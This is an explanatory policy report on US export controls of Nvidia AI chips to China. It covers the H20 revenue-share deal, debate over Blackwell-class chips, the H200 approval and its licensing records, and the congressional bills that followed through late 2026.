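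The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that China already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as its own companies catch up. This is another difficulty for Lutnick's plan, because developers who prefer Nvidia may not be free to choose it.

In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* described a grey market in smuggled chips that was growing faster than regulators could contain it. The more chips reach China this way, the less H20 licensing decisions can do to protect American security or keep Chinese customers.

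### Security permission for a price

Tobin, who had signed the July letter, gave Sevastopulo the best-known line against the fee. "What's next — letting Lockheed Martin sell F-35s to China for a 15% commission?" she asked. The F-35 is an American stealth fighter, and giving the Treasury a share of the proceeds would not make it safe to sell one to Beijing. The H20 is a less clear-cut case because it has civilian uses, but the fee doesn't make selling it any safer either and can only compensate the government for the risk.

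Some Democrats had objected to bargaining with export controls before the 15 percent deal. On July 27, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, and Gregory Meeks wrote to Lutnick about the link he and Bessent had drawn between the H20 and the trade talks. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), they cited June testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that controls rested on security and foreign policy assessments. They argued that either the April restriction had been a bluff or the government was now giving up real security for trade concessions.

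A third possibility is that officials saw a real but modest risk and thought the concessions were worth it. Even then, allies might doubt American sincerity the next time Washington asked them to restrict their own exports to China, as Krishnamoorthi and Meeks pointed out.

When the 15 percent deal became public, Krishnamoorthi called it "a dangerous misuse of export controls", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. lawmaker slams reported Nvidia, AMD China export arrangement*. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), Moolenaar questioned the legal basis for the payment and said it should not set a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. His argument holds even if the H20 is harmless, because a government that earns revenue from each approval has a reason to approve more dangerous chips later.

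Bessent, who had called the deal a "beta test" for other industries, saw the precedent as an advantage. Export Compliance Daily reported that he expected Nvidia to become the standard for Chinese technology while American taxpayers received a share, and that he promised the government would not sell advanced chips. He said the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". In Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025), White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration could both raise revenue and protect national security.

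That is possible for any one sale if officials decide on security first and discuss money afterward. But four months later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200, this time for 25 percent. Moolenaar had warned about this kind of sequence, and it makes Bessent's assurance about advanced chips look weak, though it doesn't prove that revenue drove the decision.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is the clearest example of someone who accepted the sales but rejected the fee. His office told NOTUS, for *Critics of Trump's Chip Deal Say It's Undercutting His Efforts*, that he supported export licenses for Nvidia and AMD but objected to linking them to revenue. The two objections are easy to confuse. The same article presents the phrase "a strategic misstep" as criticism of the 15 percent deal, though the experts had used it in July about the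 sales themselves.

### Where the parties divided

Both Republicans and Democrats opposed the sale from the start. Moolenaar, a Republican, and Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, both wrote to Lutnick in July, and the 20 experts included former Trump officials and Thompson, who had served under Obama. Criticism of the fee was also bipartisan, and the Republicans who spoke against it included Moolenaar and Don Bacon of Nebraska.

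Democrats, though, wrote the joint congressional letters against the fee. On August 15, Warner, Chuck Schumer and four other senior Senate Democrats told Trump that he was trading away a military advantage for "in effect, a commission", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025). They gave the administration a week to explain how it would collect and spend the money. In September, Linda Sánchez and 14 other Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee asked Trump to reverse the deal, according to her office's *Sánchez, Ways and Means colleagues to Trump* (2025).

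Democrats were also more willing to attack the administration's motives. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Slotkin (2025), Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wrote that the administration had "repeatedly caved" to China. Moolenaar instead praised the April ban, reminded Lutnick of his promise to stop China from using American tools to compete, and asked for a briefing.

Desai answered the critics in partisan terms, telling NOTUS that Democrats and "irrelevant 'experts'" had stayed silent while the Biden administration let Nvidia sell H20s to China. Nvidia did sell the chip there legally in 2024. But the Institute for Progress said the alarm came later because inference became important to frontier development only recently, after the government had written its rules around training. The charge of partisanship hardly fits Pottinger, Feith or Tobin, who had all worked for Trump.

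## Did the United States allow Blackwell-class chips?

As of early December 2026, the United States still did not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell-class chips to China. Trump raised the idea in August 2025, dropped it that fall, and in December approved the H200, the strongest chip of the older Hopper generation. BIS then licensed nearly 580,000 H200s, but few reached the Chinese mainland because Beijing held most of them back. Congress is now close to writing the Blackwell ban into law.

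### What the B30A would have offered

Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, the B300, has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A, the reduced version for China, would reportedly have had one die and four stacks. It would have delivered half the B300's performance at about half the price, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

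US export rules measure chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 2,368. Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia’s B30A Could Destroy the U.S.’s AI Advantage* puts the B300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second, which it reaches with 4-bit numbers. The B30A has half that speed, so it scores 30,000 (7,500 × 4), more than 12 times the H20's score.

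| | H20 | H200 | B30A (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 30,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | about 2,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 4.0 |

The B30A is nearly twice as powerful as the H200 by the official measure, but much of that lead comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot do. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, found that leading AI companies more commonly used 8-bit numbers and that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit ones. They put a Blackwell chip at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the B30A, at half the size, would be only about a quarter faster than the H200. McGuire pointed out that the H200 also has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A. The B30A, which Trump refused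 to sell, and the H200, which he approved, were therefore closer in performance than their generations suggest, at least until developers learn to train models with 4-bit numbers.

Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Khan and colleagues put the extra cost at about 50 percent for H200s.

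The institute worried mainly that exports would shrink the American lead in total computing power. It assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, that three-quarters would stay in the United States, and that China would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. With B30A sales, the ratio would fall to about four or less, and in the most aggressive scenario China would gain slightly more than the United States.

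China's own output is so small that almost any large import would be big by comparison. The direction of these ratios is therefore hard to dispute, but their exact size is very sensitive to the assumptions. In IFP's model, smuggling just 4 percent of American chips would cut the lead from 31 times to about 11.

### Trump's offer and the meeting with Xi

At the August 11 press conference where he confirmed the 15 percent deal, Trump ruled out selling China the full Blackwell chip, which he said no other country would have for five years. He was open to a weaker version and suggested that Nvidia could "take 30% to 50% off of it". A chip reduced by that much would still have been 12 to 17 times as powerful as the H20. Later that month, Reuters reported that the B30A would have a single-die design.

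Chinese regulators barred purchases of the H20 and of another scaled-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Like McGuire, the Institute for Progress thought this might be a bargaining tactic, in this case to get the B30A. Huang was pressing Trump to allow Blackwell sales, and Trump was due to meet Xi in South Korea on October 30.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump planned to raise Huang's request with Xi until his senior advisers objected almost unanimously. The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China* names Secretary of State Marco Rubio among those who warned that the sales would endanger national security. The Journal also named US trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick. Lutnick had defended the H20 sales, but a B30A would have far exceeded his "one step ahead" standard.

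After the meeting, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) reported that he expected China to keep talking with Nvidia. Senior officials also said that Blackwell had not come up, according to The Wire China. This fits the Journal's account, which also gives the reason Trump didn't raise it. Khan and colleagues write that Trump "denied" China the B30A in the trade negotiations. That could still be true if Chinese officials asked for it at a lower level.

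In early November, Trump said that the United States would not let anyone else have the most advanced chips. His statement did not clearly cover a reduced version, but the administration did not approve one.

Sevastopulo's known contribution to this story is the August report on the 15 percent deal. Accounts of what followed credit the main disclosures to other outlets: the B30A's design to Reuters, the advisers' opposition to the Journal, the coming H200 approval to Semafor, and the reasoning behind that approval to Bloomberg. None of these accounts credits Sevastopulo with a disclosure about Blackwell or the H200.

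### The H200 approval

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. He said he had told Xi, who "responded positively". *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that the deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and that other American chipmakers would get the same terms. Nvidia said that having the Commerce Department vet the buyers struck "a thoughtful balance", according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* (Boak, 2025).

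Several Senate Democrats called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure". They said the H200 would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks. They also noted that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had said its biggest obstacle was a lack of advanced American-designed chips. Most Republicans avoided public criticism, but Axios reported that several in both chambers were privately unhappy.

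The approval also had defenders outside the administration. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted" and that the H200 would give China good American chips but not the best ones.

### Was Huawei already comparable?

Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump allowed H200 sales because he concluded they carried a lower security risk, as Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered everything from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market with them and overwhelming Huawei.

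The word "systems" matters because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, can match or beat a smaller Nvidia server in total processing power. Huawei is still behind chip for chip. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same processing power as the H200 but less memory bandwidth. Khan and colleagues note that Huawei's own plans do not include a chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027.

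McGuire, who worked at the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), made the same point in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. He added that, according to Huawei's published roadmap, the chips it planned for 2026 would be weaker than its best existing ones.

The number of chips Huawei can make is a bigger problem for the administration's argument. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would produce only enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. It also reported that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened. If so, H200s, like H20s, would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

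However, these estimates come from opponents of the sales and rely largely on models of China's manufacturing capacity. A count of the Ascend chips Huawei delivered in 2026 would be a better test.

Two other CFR experts objected for different reasons. Michael Horowitz thought China might reject the H200 and come back "demanding the Blackwell or something else". Zongyuan Zoe Liu argued that imposing controls and then relaxing them gives China a reason to become self-sufficient and teaches it that Washington backs down. Liu's objection would hold even if Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's.

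### The conditions on H200 sales

The BIS rule of January 2026 allows licenses for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, which includes the H200 but would exclude a B30A. The rule also caps each product's exports to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay any American order, that the chips will not serve military purposes, and that the Chinese buyers screen their own customers.

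McGuire doubted in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that exporters could credibly make some of these promises or that the Commerce Department could prove them false. The most likely buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

McGuire also thought the cap could lead to Blackwell sales. If older chips can be sold to China at a fixed ratio to American sales, a later administration could apply the same formula to the next generation. McGuire calculated that this could permit the sale of 2.5 million GB300s, a Blackwell product, in 2027. The rule does not require that step, but Trump's argument for the H200 will apply equally well to Blackwell once it is the older generation.

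### Licensed but mostly undelivered

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS licensing records in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) gives the H200 total as 579,868. That agrees with the records, which list another 300,000 chips from AMD.

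The total is close to the 890,000 that IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated the cap would allow, so BIS may have approved nearly as much as its rule permitted. The licensed H200s equal about 153,000 B300s in total processing performance. If they had all arrived in 2026, they would have nearly doubled the new supply that the Institute for Progress projected for China.

But the records mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". "Washington may approve the chips, but Beijing still has to let them in," Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies had told Kapoor in December 2025, and events bore him out:

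- **July 2026:** Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.
- **August 2026:** Nvidia reported that its first H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data center revenue for the quarter to July 26. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, added that the company's next forecast assumed no such revenue from China.
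- **November 2026:** Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter to October 25, then said it had stopped shipping them.

Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

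The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion in H200 sales to China over the two quarters, which is at most about $5,500 for each chip counted in Hong Kong and a fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the count is too high.

The two governments' conditions may explain why the chips were in Hong Kong. Beijing required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But BIS presumes it will deny licenses for Chinese-owned data centers outside China, so Chinese buyers had few places to install the chips.

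### Chinese companies and data centers abroad

An export ban on a chip does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting time on one in another country, and Chinese companies increasingly did this after 2022. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites one analyst's estimate that foreign data centers supplied about 30 percent of their AI computing power. The Institute for Progress had projected that this rented capacity would equal about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Even the lower figure is well above the total number of H200s BIS had licensed.

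On November 16, 2026, BIS announced rules that require data centers outside the United States to get an American license before providing Chinese clients with significant computing power. The rules took effect three days later. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data center plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance.

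These rules may matter more to Chinese developers than the H200 licenses did, because they restrict computing power the developers were already using, while most of the H200s never arrived. It is too early to say how strictly BIS will enforce the rules or how many licenses it will grant.

### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers tried several ways to limit chip sales. The GAIN AI Act, by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China. It passed the Senate in 2025 but did not become law. Banks says the January rule adopted the act's core principles, and the promise the rule requires about American orders does resemble the act's requirement.

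Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act less than two weeks after the H200 announcement. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to the way Congress oversees arms sales. The administration would have to notify lawmakers of chip sales to adversaries if the chips were at least as capable as the H20. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In March, the committee also advanced the Chip Security Act, which aims to keep exported chips from being diverted to buyers such as the Chinese military.

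Banks's Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act is softer on the H200. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. Weaker chips could still go to China under individual licenses if the Commerce Department certified that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access. Banks presented the bill as reinforcing Trump's policy, which probably made it easier for Republicans to support.

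In July, senators put the measure into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that it was one of three export control measures aimed at China, and that Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains.

Turmoil at Nvidia in November then helped the bills. Huang resigned amid security allegations, which Reuters expected to lead to tighter laws, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). California's attorney general also began investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. The board reinstated Huang on November 23 and set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export-control compliance. This left Huang, the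 most prominent advocate of selling to China, with less room to argue for it.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the three measures to the final defense bill. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The leaders had not yet released the bill's text, and both chambers still had to pass it. If they do and Trump signs it, no administration can approve a Blackwell-class chip for China before about mid-2028 unless Congress changes the law again.
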